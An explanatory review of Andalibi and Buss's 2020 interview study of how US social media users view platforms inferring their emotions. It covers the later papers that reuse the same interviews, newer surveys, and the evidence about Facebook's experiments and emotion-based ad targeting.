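# Andalibi and Buss, "The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media" (2020)

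## What the study asked and how the interviews were done

*The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* is a 2020 paper by Nazanin Andalibi and Justin Buss of the University of Michigan about software that infers people's feelings from what they post. They interviewed 13 adult social media users in the United States and presented the results at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Most participants disliked the idea of such software, many found it invasive or frightening, and some objected to it whatever its purpose. Andalibi and Buss conclude that researchers, companies and policymakers should treat data about emotions as sensitive, much as people already treat data about their health or finances.

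Emotion recognition is the use of software to infer a person's emotional state from data such as posts, voice, face or body signals. Systems that also respond to the inferred emotion, for example by choosing an advertisement to suit a mood, are called Emotion AI. Andalibi and Buss use "emotional data" for any data from which someone could infer an emotional state, whether or not the person stated it. This definition is wide because it depends on what software can extract. A folder of holiday pictures, for example, becomes emotional data once a program can guess moods from it. They also distinguish detection, which concerns what a person feels when posting, from prediction, which concerns what the person will feel later.

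A direct statement such as "I am sad" is easy to classify. The simplest programs check each post against lists of emotional words, so "sad" marks the post as negative. The same method would mark "I am not happy" as positive, because "happy" is on the positive list. Machine learning works better. Developers train a program on posts that people have already labelled, and it learns which words and phrases appear more often under each label. It gives each phrase a weight and scores a new post by adding up the weights.

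Andalibi and Buss give the example of a black-and-white picture that someone took while feeling sad. A photograph has no words to look up, so developers need images from people whose mental state they know by some other means, such as a questionnaire. They train a model to find visual features, perhaps colour or brightness, that differ between people in different states, and the model scores new pictures by their resemblance to the old ones. Researchers had already used such methods to look for depression in Instagram images that didn't mention it. The result is a statistical guess that can be wrong, since many people take black-and-white pictures when they aren't sad.

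Much of the computing research sorts feelings into the six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman identified as basic and universal: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Critics reject the short list, its universality and the idea that a face reliably reveals a feeling, while others defend the approach. Machine learning has not settled the question, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026).

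### What platforms were doing by 2019

Andalibi and Buss report that Google, Facebook, Amazon, Snapchat, Spotify and IBM all either used emotion recognition by 2019 or had filed patents on it. The companies disclosed so little that outsiders could seldom tell whether a company was using the technology or had only filed patents, though Facebook had published details of two projects.

One was an experiment on the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts that users see when they open the site. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), Kramer, Guillory and Hancock tested whether moods spread between friends through text alone. For a week in January 2012, they altered the feeds of 689,003 people. Their software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the matching list. It then hid some of the positive posts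 from one group of users and some of the negative posts from another, while control groups lost posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect.

The effect was tiny, but the experiment caused a public outcry, largely because nobody had asked the users' permission. The researchers had counted agreement to Facebook's data policy as informed consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that the data collection may not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. He added that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow federal rules on research with human subjects.

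The other project looked for users at risk of suicide. Facebook announced in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) that it was using AI to decide which reported posts, videos and live streams its staff should review first, so that they could alert first responders sooner where necessary. Facebook's *Under the hood* (2018) explains how the system worked, though the company has since warned that the account may be out of date. Engineers began with a list of keywords, which failed because it also matched posts that weren't serious, such as those from people saying they had so much homework they wanted to kill themselves. They then trained a classifier on posts that friends and family had reported and staff had judged. It scored each post using the wording, the time of day, the day of the week and the comments underneath, since a friend asking "Are you OK?" is a strong signal. A post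 with a high enough score went to a trained reviewer, who decided whether to offer the person support. Facebook (2018) explained elsewhere that the big improvement came from training the classifier on false alarms like the homework posts, which users had flagged and reviewers had cleared.

### The gap the authors saw

Andrew McStay's research in the UK was the closest earlier work. He had conducted 100 interviews with technologists, regulators and others with a professional stake in emotion recognition, and held a workshop with members of the same groups to develop ethical guidelines. Neither the interviews nor the workshop included the people whose data the technology uses.

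McStay did survey about 2,000 members of the public on emotion capture through social media, outdoor advertising, gaming, interactive films and voice analysis on phones. In LSE Business Review's *Tech firms want to detect your emotions* (2017), he reported that 50.6% of UK citizens were "not OK" with any form of it. Andalibi and Buss report that another 30.6% were comfortable if the data were anonymous, 8.2% were comfortable even if the inferences were linked to them, and 10.4% were unsure. Nearly four in ten therefore accepted the technology on some terms. A brief survey like this measures how comfortable people are but not why, and Andalibi and Buss expected that Americans might answer differently because their regulations and privacy norms differ.

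American evidence was thinner on this point. In 2018 the Pew Research Center had surveyed users about how they felt about social media companies using their data for four purposes, from recommending events to showing political messages, but the survey did not mention emotions. Other researchers had asked people about mining Twitter for signs of depression, and found them more comfortable with monitoring whole populations than individuals. The authors' claim that attitudes were "unknown" is therefore a little strong, but nobody had interviewed American users at length about what they thought of a platform inferring their feelings, and why.

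### Recruitment and sample

Andalibi and Buss found their interviewees with a short screening survey. They posted it on their own social media accounts, where other users shared it widely, and on the Detroit and Houston pages of the classified-ad site Craigslist. They chose the two cities for their diversity. The survey ended early for anyone who was under 18, lived outside the United States or did not use social media. Everyone else answered questions about good and bad personal experiences in the past year, whether and where they had posted about those experiences, and their age, gender, race and education.

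Of the 100 people who responded, the authors invited 20 and interviewed the 13 who followed up. They wanted people who had posted about both a good experience, such as a new job or a house purchase, and a bad one, such as a break-up or an illness, so that each conversation could start from real posts. They sent the invitations in stages, checking each time who was still missing from the sample. They held the interviews by phone or video in the summer of 2019. The interviews lasted 77 to 120 minutes, averaging 106, and each interviewee received $30. Three interviewees knew one of the authors, so the other author interviewed them.

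Nine of the 13 participants were women, one was a man, and three described themselves as agender, genderfluid and genderqueer. Five were people of colour. Participants were aged 20 to 58, but eight were under 30. Eleven had a college or graduate education. All posted on at least one social media platform every week, and eleven used Facebook.

It is hard to say which way this selection biases the answers. Everyone in the sample had chosen to share something painful online, which suggests they were more comfortable with exposure than average. But several already had privacy worries unrelated to emotions, which the authors list as a possible self-selection bias. People who never post about their feelings are missing from the sample, although software can make inferences about them too.

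### The scenario

Few people have knowingly dealt with emotion recognition, so Andalibi and Buss used scenarios, which are imagined situations that draw out a person's attitude to an unfamiliar technology. The scenario text appears in two later papers that use the same interviews, Roemmich and Andalibi's *Data Subjects' Conceptualizations of and Attitudes Toward Automatic Emotion Recognition-Enabled Wellbeing Interventions* (2021) and Grill and Andalibi's *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy* (2022). In paraphrase, Andalibi and Buss asked interviewees to think of a personal experience that had caused bad feelings and that they had posted about on their usual platform, saying clearly how they felt. They were then asked to imagine that the platform had used software to detect their emotions when they posted. A matching scenario dealt with good feelings.

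In one variant, the person had only dropped a hint so vague that perhaps no reader would understand it. In the other, the person had posted nothing about the experience but might have shopped, searched or read about it online.

Suppose an interviewee had lost her job and written on Facebook that she was frightened about money. (The example is invented, but it follows the published protocol.) The interviewer would first ask how she used Facebook, why she had shared the news, what she thought happened to the post afterwards and what emotions meant to her. The interviewee would then open a Google document and read the scenario with her own post in mind, imagining that Facebook's software had detected her fear. The interviewer would ask how she felt about that and why, whether knowing about it would change what she posted, and whether it could harm or help her. The next questions were how she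 would feel if Facebook used the post to predict her mood in the coming weeks, and why a company might want to do that. Later questions covered uses such as advertising and support for her wellbeing. In the hinted variant of the scenario, she might have posted only a gloomy song lyric, and in the silent variant she might only have looked up unemployment benefits. If time allowed, the interviewer would repeat the questions about a happier post.

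The researchers tried to word the scenarios neutrally and had colleagues check them for clarity. They deliberately left details out of the basic text, such as the purpose of the inference and its error rate, so one interviewee could picture something like the News Feed experiment while another pictured a suicide-prevention team. This suits a study of what comes to people's minds, but a negative first reaction may be a reaction to a use that the interviewee imagined.

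A more avoidable limitation is that the researchers did not match answers to variants. The variants differed in how much the person had disclosed, which matters for the authors' broad definition of emotional data, but interviewees moved back and forth between them as they talked. We therefore cannot tell from the interviews whether people mind an inference from their silence more than an inference from a plain statement.

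### Coding, and what the design can show

The researchers coded the transcripts, which means they attached a short label to each relevant passage and then grouped similar labels into themes. Grill and Andalibi give "wanting transparency in how detections are used" as an example of a label. One researcher coded five interviews, and the two then reviewed every label together, refined the list and sorted it into themes. The same researcher coded five more interviews, adding themes where the existing ones did not fit, and then the last three, which produced no new themes. The team had also begun to hear similar accounts from different people, and it stopped recruiting.

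This is a standard procedure for interview research, and it gives some assurance that the main themes did not depend on one talkative person, but less that the list of themes is complete. If one in five people like these interviewees held some further view, the chance that none of the last three would mention it is about 51%. A view held by one person in ten would be absent from all 13 interviews about a quarter of the time, even with random sampling, and this sample was young, educated and included almost no men.

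Long interviews are good at bringing out a range of reasons, including some that a questionnaire's author would not have thought to list. If one interviewee explains that she fears a loop in which sad posts bring her sadder articles, a designer or survey researcher can take that fear seriously without knowing how many people share it.

The study cannot show how common any attitude is, because its sample is small and, as Andalibi and Buss say, not representative. Even if the 13 participants had been drawn at random from all American users, nine of them sharing a view would be compatible with anywhere from roughly 42% to 87% of users holding it.

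The interviews also can't show what people would do if a platform announced that it was reading their emotions. Andalibi and Buss argue that in emotional settings people behave much as they say they will when they respond to scenarios, but the work they cite for this is a 1998 article on drug injecting and HIV risk, a very different subject from deleting a Facebook account. They don't rely heavily on this argument. Their stated aim was to learn what people value, and they treat remarks about quitting or posting less as evidence of those values.

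## What participants said about emotion recognition and its risks

Most of the interviewees' objections came from their beliefs about emotions in general. Andalibi and Buss, who call the interviewees P1 to P13, report three such beliefs, each associated with its own worry.

Participants who believed that emotions drive behaviour worried about manipulation. P6 described emotions as part of the body's "driving force". P5 thought that anyone who really knew how another person felt would have a key to that person's thinking and could use it to control them.

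Participants also considered emotions intimate. P3 compared emotional data to a therapist's notes, which only the therapist can understand, and P4 didn't want her feelings to enter professional settings. On this view, a platform invades someone's privacy by inferring their feelings, even if it never uses the result.

Finally, participants thought emotions were too complex for software to get right. P1 said that even the person having an emotion finds it hard to define, and that there are "a million things in between" happy, sad and angry. P3 said that everyone feels happiness or sadness differently. If they are right, a program that sorts posts into a few categories will often be wrong.

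P10 feared both that software would read people too well and that it would misread them. These fears are compatible, because an advertiser who reaches millions of people can profit from guesses that are only a little better than chance, while the people the software misjudges are still affected by its mistakes.

### Detection and prediction

Several complaints about emotion detection concerned permission and secrecy. P11 called it intrusive because nobody, including him, had given permission. P12 said she would be upset to find out later that a platform had been detecting her emotions, and compared it to having cameras inside the house. A platform could address both complaints by asking first, but it would have to ask more noticeably than in a clause in a data policy.

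One participant, P3, felt that the platform was trying to be another person who understood them, and that they had no control over how it did so. Andalibi and Buss compare this with face-to-face conversation, where you can often see that a friend has misunderstood you and correct them. This is harder on social media, where you may not know how readers interpret a post, and harder still with software, because you may not know that it has inferred anything.

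Other participants were frightened. P2 was scared that algorithms could "so easily see into who we are". P5 thought of *1984* and wondered whether companies wanted to control the population, though she attributed some of this to her own paranoia.

Some participants were less comfortable with software predicting their emotions than detecting them. P4 would have accepted detection, but not software working out how she would feel in the future. P13 also found it stranger for a platform to predict her feelings than to see how she felt at that moment. P3 could tolerate a company storing their data on a server, but not actively reading it to understand their future.

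P7 gave two reasons for disliking prediction. She couldn't predict her own feelings half the time, so she found it odd that a platform would try. This is a weak argument against the technology, since other people sometimes spot patterns in our moods that we miss. She also said that she was in control of her emotions and decisions, and that a company had no business telling her what she would feel tomorrow or in a year. A correct prediction would offend her as much as a wrong one, so better software would not resolve this objection.

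### Whether the purpose matters

P7's second reason puts her among the participants who objected to emotion recognition whatever its purpose. P3 was another, saying, "Good or bad it's still an invasion of privacy." P5 first said her view would depend on the purpose, then decided she would feel negatively even about an innocent one, because platforms had no need to recognize emotions at all.

Other participants' concerns depended on how the predictions would be used. P2 said that prediction in itself didn't particularly bother her, but it would bother her a lot if the predictions reached someone with direct power over her who believed them and treated her accordingly. P8 didn't think the software's existence alone would harm her, but some uses of it could, and she would worry if she didn't know what a company planned to do with the information.

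Andalibi and Buss don't say how many people stood on each side, and the division between them isn't clear. P7 objected to prediction itself, but she also singled out one use as harmful, advertising expensive things to people who felt vulnerable. She could consistently object to all prediction and think some uses worse than others. P2 was relaxed about the fact of prediction but had called detection scary. The distinction still matters in practice, because a company that announced a harmless purpose and kept to it might reassure P8 but wouldn't address P3's objection.

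Andalibi and Buss describe four of the 13 participants as "not entirely uncomfortable" with emotion recognition. One, P9, said people make assumptions about one another all the time, so she didn't find it disturbing for software to do the same, though she wanted to know how it made its predictions. Another, P12, wasn't bothered because she never posted anything "too crazy and radical".

P12 also compared emotion detection to cameras in the house, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two remarks. She may have minded the secrecy more than the inference, since her complaint was about finding out later, or she may have been picturing different things at different points in a long conversation. P9 thought that advertisements aimed at people's emotions were harmful, so both of the quoted members of the less worried group had a serious objection to some form of the technology.

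P12's reason for not worrying is also doubtful. Careful posting protects people from software that looks for controversial opinions, but a system that infers mood can use much blander information, such as the time of day, which Facebook's suicide-prevention classifier used. Andalibi and Buss add that other participants were still uncomfortable, though their posts were just as uncontroversial.

### What participants said they would do

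Before the interviewers raised emotion recognition, participants often said they accepted having little privacy on social media in exchange for friends and support. Many thought that knowing about emotion recognition would change this trade-off. P11 said he would probably delete his account, or at least post far less, because he would feel "uncomfortable and violated". P5 imagined collecting phone numbers from everyone she loved and texting them instead. P8 and P10 expected to stay but be more guarded. P10 would post vaguer things unless the matter was important, and thought that users who knew about such an algorithm would find it hard to resist trying to game it.

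P10 was concerned that if emotion recognition software works, a company would know who you are behind your online persona. But P10 thought it would be just as bad if people responded by hiding everything that matters to them, because then "everyone online becomes super fake" and nobody knows anyone.

People often don't do what they say they will, and the interviews give some reason to doubt that these participants would. P12 didn't want to leave Facebook, because too many of her friends were there. P2 suspected that platforms were already using emotion recognition to choose what she saw, but she still used them. Most of the others were also still on Facebook well after it had announced its suicide-prevention software, although they may not have known about the software.

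Andalibi and Buss reply that they wanted to learn what people value, not to forecast behaviour. This reply is good but limited. P11's talk of deleting his account shows how seriously he takes the intrusion, whether or not he would ever do it. But Andalibi and Buss also warn that people who rely on social media for support could suffer if they left or posted less. That harm would occur only if people actually did so. The more modest predictions, such as posting more vaguely, are easier to believe, because this is a small change and some participants were already doing it to protect their privacy.

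### Manipulation, and the evidence from advertising

Andalibi and Buss sort the dangers participants described into five risks to individuals and one to society. Participants described several forms of manipulation. P3 imagined a criminal learning what made them happy, then emailing them something similar to hack into their accounts. P9 was more concerned with ordinary marketing. She reasoned that most consumers already don't understand what they are doing with their emotions, so an advertiser who times a pitch to a feeling gets them to buy without reflection, which she called "living without thinking".

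There is some evidence on whether platforms have done this, mostly about Facebook and teenagers. In 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on research into young users, which Facebook had shared with an advertiser. Sarah Wynn-Williams, formerly Facebook's director of global public policy, later wrote in a memoir that a leaked document showed the company offering advertisers the chance to reach 13- to 17-year-olds when they felt "worthless", "insecure" or "stressed".

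Facebook called the premise of the newspaper story misleading in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017). It said that it offered no tools to target people by emotional state, and that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It also said that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. It admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review process.

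Wynn-Williams contradicted this under oath eight years later, on 9 April 2025, in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that Lima-Strong (2025) published in *Transcript*. She said that Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds were feeling worthless, helpless or like a failure, and that it told advertisers, who know that people buy more when they feel bad about themselves. If a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, for example, she said the company would take that as a good time to sell her a beauty product. She recalled telling a business leader at Facebook that it didn't need to do this. He answered that advertisers really wanted to reach this age group and that the company should be "trumpeting it from the rooftops".

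Wynn-Williams (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, gave the senators a fuller account in writing. She said the company worked out people's emotional states from their posts (including deleted ones), photos, comments and private conversations, along with financial, health and browsing data from brokers. She said it then sold advertisers access to people in the emotional states they wanted, and that the practice was widespread throughout her years there, from 2011 to 2017.

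The two documents she cited in support are weaker evidence than her own recollection. One is a patent application on inferring personality traits, such as emotional stability, from users' communications. Companies file patents on many things they never build, and a stable trait is different from a passing mood. The other is marketing research from 2016 on how brands could "tap into emotions", which could describe either the content of an advertisement or the choice of who sees it.

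Meta, as the company is now called, rejected her testimony. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), it called what she said "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", but the only specific claim the quoted statement went on to address was about China. Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, noted in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta kept pointing to its 2017 denial about teenagers and advertising (Grassley, 2025). He had by then obtained internal messages about that denial. In one exchange, Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's vice president for global public policy, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it didn't target people by insecurity or how they were feeling. "That's correct, unfortunately," replied Rob Sherman, then its deputy chief privacy officer. In another, an employee mentioned research on young mothers and their emotional state, and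 called it a slippery slope because there was "some level" of behavioural targeting.

Sherman's reply shows that a senior privacy official doubted whether Facebook could give the assurance that its public statement appeared to give. It does not prove that Facebook sold access to unhappy teenagers. He may have meant that advertisers could reach people in a certain mood indirectly, by targeting behaviour that tends to accompany it, and that the company couldn't rule this out.

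Grassley's office later obtained a draft presentation on a 2014 Facebook study of 1,000 people aged 13 to 24. The study looked at which emotional triggers lead young people to share material from brands, and its intended audience included agencies, brands and customers. In *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta’s Emotional Targeting of Children* (2025), from Chuck Grassley's office, three senators argued that this appeared to contradict the 2017 statement. It seems to me weaker evidence than the messages, because a company can study what moves young people in general without having a tool that identifies those who are sad today. The senators also wrote that Meta had not questioned the accuracy of the messages. Meta had sent them already public research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls and directed them to a policy on new targeting categories that it updated after the *Australian*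 story. Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) complained in March that Meta still hadn't answered fully, and Grassley (2026) repeated the complaint in July.

Facebook's own statement therefore establishes that it analysed how young people expressed themselves and gave the results to a marketer. The claim that it sold access to individual teenagers according to their mood rests mainly on Wynn-Williams's account. She was senior and testified under oath, but she was in a bitter legal dispute with the company, which had fired her in 2017. None of this evidence shows whether advertisements targeted by mood sold more than ordinary ones. P9's worry was reasonable in 2019, and the later disclosures make it more so.

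### Unequal harm and P2's feedback loop

The same inference can harm one person and not another. P10 could not think of a way emotion recognition would harm them personally, but expected that people with less privilege would suffer, perhaps through higher insurance rates. P7's example of expensive goods advertised to vulnerable people is similar, because an advertisement that a contented person ignores may influence someone in distress.

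P2, who has depression, worried about how the software would affect people's mental health. She had already noticed that Facebook was sometimes bad for her emotional health, and she described how emotion recognition could make this worse. If she wrote a post while feeling low, the software could label her as depressed, and the platform could then show her articles that depressed people tend to read. She would open them because they matched her mood, and the platform would treat each click as a sign of interest and show her more like them. The articles would make her feel worse, and her next post would be gloomier.

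How far her mood falls depends on how strongly each round affects the next. Suppose a bad day lowers her mood by one point, and the articles she sees as a result lower it by another *r* points. That fall brings darker articles, which lower it by another *r*² points, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the total fall is 1/(1 − *r*) points. When *r* is 0.1, the loop adds only about a tenth to the original fall, and when *r* is 0.5, it doubles the fall. If *r* is 1 or more, her mood would keep falling until something outside the loop stopped it.

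Nobody measured *r* for P2. The tiny effect in the News Feed experiment is weak evidence that *r* is small for most people. But the effect was an average over all users, and the researchers measured words rather than mood and did not choose posts to match anyone's depression. Someone who is already ill and seeks out bleak articles could have a much higher *r* than the average user.

The loop could also happen without emotion recognition. A feed that only counts clicks would drift the same way once P2 had opened a few sad articles. Emotion recognition would let the loop start sooner, from the first sad post. It could equally help break the loop if the platform used the label to show her fewer such articles, so its effect here depends largely on its purpose.

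Even well-meant uses might do harm, though. P6 pointed out that data about people go out of date as their states change. She imagined someone who had overcome a heroin addiction a year earlier. An advertisement for help with addiction could put that person back in a bad frame of mind.

### Records that outlast the person, and who answers for them

P10 was troubled by records that, unlike the old one in P6's example, might never have been true. They imagined the year 2200, when they would be long dead and a machine's guess might be the only record left of their feelings. Because they had expressed nothing at the time, no one could check the guess against their own words, and people would assume it was right. P10 called this "an emotion of record".

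This is more likely than it sounds because of how classifiers work. The software produces a score, say a 60% chance that the writer of a post was sad. If the company stores only the label "sad", the record no longer shows that uncertainty. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, four in ten labels stored at that level would be wrong, and a later reader couldn't tell which. P5 saw a more immediate version of the same danger in attempts to identify people who might be a risk to society, because the software would be used to predict things that hadn't happened and might never happen.

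One participant, P3, feared that if an algorithm told them to do something and it ruined them, they alone would be held accountable. When a person gives the advice, P3 said, there are laws that apply. P3 wasn't against algorithms in general, but wanted companies to handle people's online lives as carefully as they would a face-to-face conversation.

American law gives P3 some support. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from much civil liability over what their users post. At the hearing Lima-Strong transcribed, Senator Dick Durbin argued for removing that protection. But P3 was talking about the platform's own algorithm, and it is less clear that Section 230 would cover a platform's own inferences.

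### Political control

P2 had the most developed argument about society as a whole. She reasoned that large companies already have a lot of political power, and that not everyone who runs them is good. If these companies can also detect and change people's feelings, they could provoke unrest or help a "fascist or totalitarian regime" take hold. Andalibi and Buss compare this to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used psychological profiles drawn from social media data to try to sway voters.

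The News Feed experiment supports only part of P2's argument. Facebook slightly shifted the emotional tone of what users wrote, and a political actor needs to sway only a small share of voters in a close election. But the experiment did not measure whether changing the emotional tone of a feed affects how people vote.

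## What later interviews and surveys add

Two later papers from the University of Michigan draw on interviews with the same 13 adult social media users in the United States as the 2020 study, so they are not replications of it. In 2021, Roemmich and Andalibi described how the participants felt about platforms trying to help users who seem distressed. In 2022, Grill and Andalibi described how accurate the participants believed emotion recognition to be, and what they wanted platforms to tell them about it. Both papers report mostly negative attitudes.

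### One set of interviews, three papers

All three papers report 100 survey responses, 20 invitations and 13 interviews, with the same interview lengths and payment. Grill and Andalibi print the same participant table as Andalibi and Buss, with the same age, gender, race, education and platforms for each participant from P1 to P13. Roemmich and Andalibi don't include a table, but their totals for gender, race and education match the one in the other two papers.

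The two later papers give the youngest participant's age as 22, where the table has 20. This is almost certainly a slip, because their average age of 32.4 matches the ages in the table and would be 32.5 if the youngest participant were 22. Both papers also thank Buss for helping to collect the data, and some remarks appear in both, such as P5's complaint that the internet is a "hive of toxic interactions".

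A reader could easily miss the overlap. Grill and Andalibi mention that their paper belongs to a larger project, but they cite the 2020 paper as previous work. Roemmich and Andalibi refer to the participants in "their study", as if Andalibi and Buss had spoken to other people. Researchers often write several papers from one set of long interviews, and these three ask different questions, but anyone who counts them as three independent studies is counting the same interviews more than once.

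The three papers draw on the same 13 participants, so treating them as separate studies would turn a view shared by nine of 13 people into one shared by 27 of 39. If the participants were a random sample, this mistake would narrow the estimated share of all users who hold that view from 42–87% to 54–81%. The papers' readings of the transcripts aren't independent either, because one team member did the first coding for all three and Grill built his analysis on the existing codes. Agreement between the papers is therefore no evidence that a view is common, but the later two include a good deal that the first left out.

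### Whether software can help

Roemmich and Andalibi studied what they call wellbeing interventions, in which software infers that someone feels bad and the platform then tries to help, for example by showing a helpline number. The interviewers kept the question broad and let participants imagine what the help would be.

Most participants doubted that software could help the way a person does. P1, who had been suicidal, said that Google shows a hotline number to people who search for ways to kill themselves, but that it hadn't seemed very effective. P3 pointed out that therapists go to graduate school, and that people may tweet when they're sad but would still rather call a friend. P9 thought support from a platform might feel nice, unless the platform was going to sell her something. P10 expected some people to get angrier if a machine told them they sounded angry and should call a number.

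P5 couldn't imagine a company building such software out of concern for people. But she also said that nearly everyone who sees her private Tumblr posts either clicks a heart or ignores them. Participants were comparing software with a therapist or a close friend, and someone who has neither may otherwise get no help at all. Roemmich and Andalibi acknowledge that their mostly college-educated participants may have had more people to turn to than most.

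A minority liked the idea better when they imagined it helping other people. P8 disliked it for herself but imagined it helping queer youth who post in moments of crisis. P6 thought it might be good for people with no family to step in, and P11 for people who were an immediate threat to themselves. Roemmich and Andalibi suspect that companies have encouraged this attitude by promoting surveillance as safety. A simpler explanation is that people in danger have much more to gain from it than participants who could call a friend.

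P8's wishes conflict, though, because software that looks for people in danger has to scan most or all posts, as Roemmich and Andalibi note, including hers. It will also raise false alarms, which worried P6, who imagined the authorities investigating someone over a misread post. False alarms easily outnumber true ones when the danger is rare. In an invented example, one user in 1,000 is in danger, and the software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 90 people in danger and 999 who are fine, so about eleven alerts in twelve would be false. A human reviewer can discard many of the false alerts, but the rest may lead to police visits, which Roemmich and Andalibi point out are more dangerous for people of colour.

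The 2021 paper also shows that the firmest objectors in the 2020 paper, P3, P5 and P7, were open to some uses of emotion recognition, though they had objected to it whatever its purpose. P3 said they could trust a new app built on neuroscience and psychiatric research. P5 could accept a study meant to help people mentally, provided they knew about it. P7 wanted such data to go to mental health research, and said that if an intervention worked and she felt better, she couldn't be upset about it. Their objection seems to have been largely to platforms doing this, for reasons they didn't trust. Some of them may still have thought it an invasion of privacy, but one worth accepting from people they trusted.

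Roemmich and Andalibi conclude that participants neither wanted nor needed these interventions, but their own evidence does not support so strong a claim. P12 said she would like information about new treatments for her condition and called it "free help". P2 thought an intervention would be a good thing as long as nobody forced it on her. Facebook's suicide-prevention system does not meet that requirement, because users cannot opt out.

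### Accuracy and openness

Several participants found accurate software worse, although companies usually treat accuracy as an improvement. P7 said she was probably more comfortable with emotion recognition if it didn't work, and that it would feel "bizarre" if it did. P3 said more accurate detection would frighten them more. P1 wasn't very worried, because they thought emotions were probably hard for computers to recognize, but added "not yet".

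P8 preferred the software to be accurate. She imagined posting a snarky remark about her child and an algorithm taking it literally and treating her as a bad parent. For advertising, P7 wanted accuracy too. After a break-up, she could accept a discount at a yoga studio, but advertisements for engagement photographers would upset her. P7's two answers are consistent if she would rather a platform didn't detect her feelings, but wants it to respond sensibly if it does.

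P10 worried that a trusted prediction could make itself come true. If an app that is usually right tells a teenager she will feel low tomorrow, she may feel low because she expects to. Grill and Andalibi add that if people learn to describe their feelings in the software's categories, the software will appear more accurate and they will trust it more. A developer who checked the predictions against users' later reports would see that they matched, but not that the software had influenced the reports.

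So more accurate software would reduce P8's problem but make P3's and P10's worse. Grill and Andalibi suggest that designers treat ambiguity and even inaccuracy as desirable. Inaccuracy alone is a poor remedy, because a program that guesses badly is more likely to misread P8's joke. Their other suggestion, that platforms collect less data and ask permission more often, would help with both problems.

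Participants also disagreed about whether the software works. Grill and Andalibi call their explanations folk theories, the informal ways people make sense of a system they can't see inside. P2 assumed predictions would be fairly good because companies hold so much data about what people buy and post, but P6 thought a platform sees only a small part of anyone's life. P9 thought people "brand themselves" online, so a picture may not reflect what its owner feels. These beliefs matter for interpreting the 2020 results because someone who finds emotion recognition harmless because they think it doesn't work may change their mind if it improves.

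All the participants found platforms too secretive, but they wanted to know different things. P10 was happy for companies to keep their algorithms secret if they published each algorithm's purpose and output. P5 wanted proof, since a company can say anything. P3 expected full disclosure to reduce their discomfort but not end it. Participants mostly wanted the information for their own decisions, such as whether to delete an account. Grill and Andalibi were troubled that nobody talked about organizing with other users, because a large company can ignore one person who leaves.

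### Surveys with new respondents

Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber have since put similar questions to a much larger group, nearly 600 people in the United States, according to *Feeling unheard* (2025) in UMSI News, from the University of Michigan School of Information. They asked about 11 settings, including social media, education, workplaces, border control and toys for children. Comfort was low in every setting, even health care, where it was highest. Unease was especially strong about social media, job interviews and consumer research. People were somewhat more comfortable with software detecting happiness and surprise than other emotions.

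This is the best evidence that the discomfort Andalibi and Buss found extends beyond their 13 participants. It also helps address a weakness of their scenarios, which left the purpose open, because the survey respondents were uneasy even about health care, where the purpose is usually to help. But comfort varied with the setting, which supports participants such as P8, who wanted to know what a company would do with the inference. A sizeable minority may also not mind the technology, even though average comfort was low. In Andrew McStay's earlier British survey, nearly four in ten people accepted it on some terms.

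The university's article seems to contradict itself about race. It lists "minorities" among the groups who are significantly less comfortable with Emotion AI, but later reports that people of colour are generally more comfortable with it than white people. The second statement is more reliable on race because it makes a specific comparison and names exceptions, such as public spaces and job interviews. The first probably refers to other minorities, such as transgender and nonbinary people. A related Michigan survey about AI in general found the same combination. UMSI News' *Transgender nonbinary and disabled people more likely view AI negatively* reports that transgender, nonbinary and disabled people had more negative views of AI, while people of colour, particularly Black participants, had more positive views than white participants.

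Andalibi and Buss report that P10, who is Black, expected emotion recognition to do more harm to people with less privilege. In the later survey, however, the racial groups at greater risk were less uncomfortable with it in most settings. This doesn't refute P10, who was talking about who would be hurt, not who would be uncomfortable, but it does mean researchers can't use a group's discomfort as a measure of its risk.

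Bakir, Laffer and McStay (2024) also found fear of manipulation in Britain. Their study, *On manipulation by emotional AI*, began with focus groups, where the subject came up mainly in connection with social media and "emotoys", toys that respond to a child's face and voice. Participants worried that companies would secretly exploit people's weaknesses, and that emotion profiling on social media would damage their ability to think rationally, which is close to P9's fear of "living without thinking". The researchers then surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults, taking care to avoid leading questions, and found large majorities concerned about manipulation in both settings. The result is useful because it comes from different researchers in a different country, but it doesn't measure how often manipulation happens.

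Other British participants were more resigned. *Human first please* asked members of the public about two large companies' patents for recommending things to people according to their emotions, and its themes included usefulness and resignation as well as unease. Andalibi and Buss also heard some resignation, from participants who assumed that platforms were already doing this, but wrote little about it compared with the stronger reactions. Resigned users may report discomfort in a survey and still keep using a platform.

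Roemmich and Andalibi also describe a survey by Ford and colleagues about Facebook using people's posts to target mental health advertisements. Respondents were uncomfortable with algorithms analysing their posts, and even more uncomfortable with human reviewers doing it. In the 2019 interviews, by contrast, participants preferred human help to software. People may want help from a human but still not want a stranger at Facebook to read their posts.

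### Workplaces and health care

The Michigan group has also studied settings where the person making the inference has more power over the person it is about. P2 had said that predictions would bother her a lot if they reached someone with direct power over her, and an employer is an obvious example. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023), in *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, analysed written answers from 395 US adults. Of these adults, 289 were chosen to represent the population and 106 came from groups the researchers wanted to hear more from, according to UMSI News' *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024). Across the whole sample, 32% had experienced or expected no benefit to themselves from Emotion AI at work.

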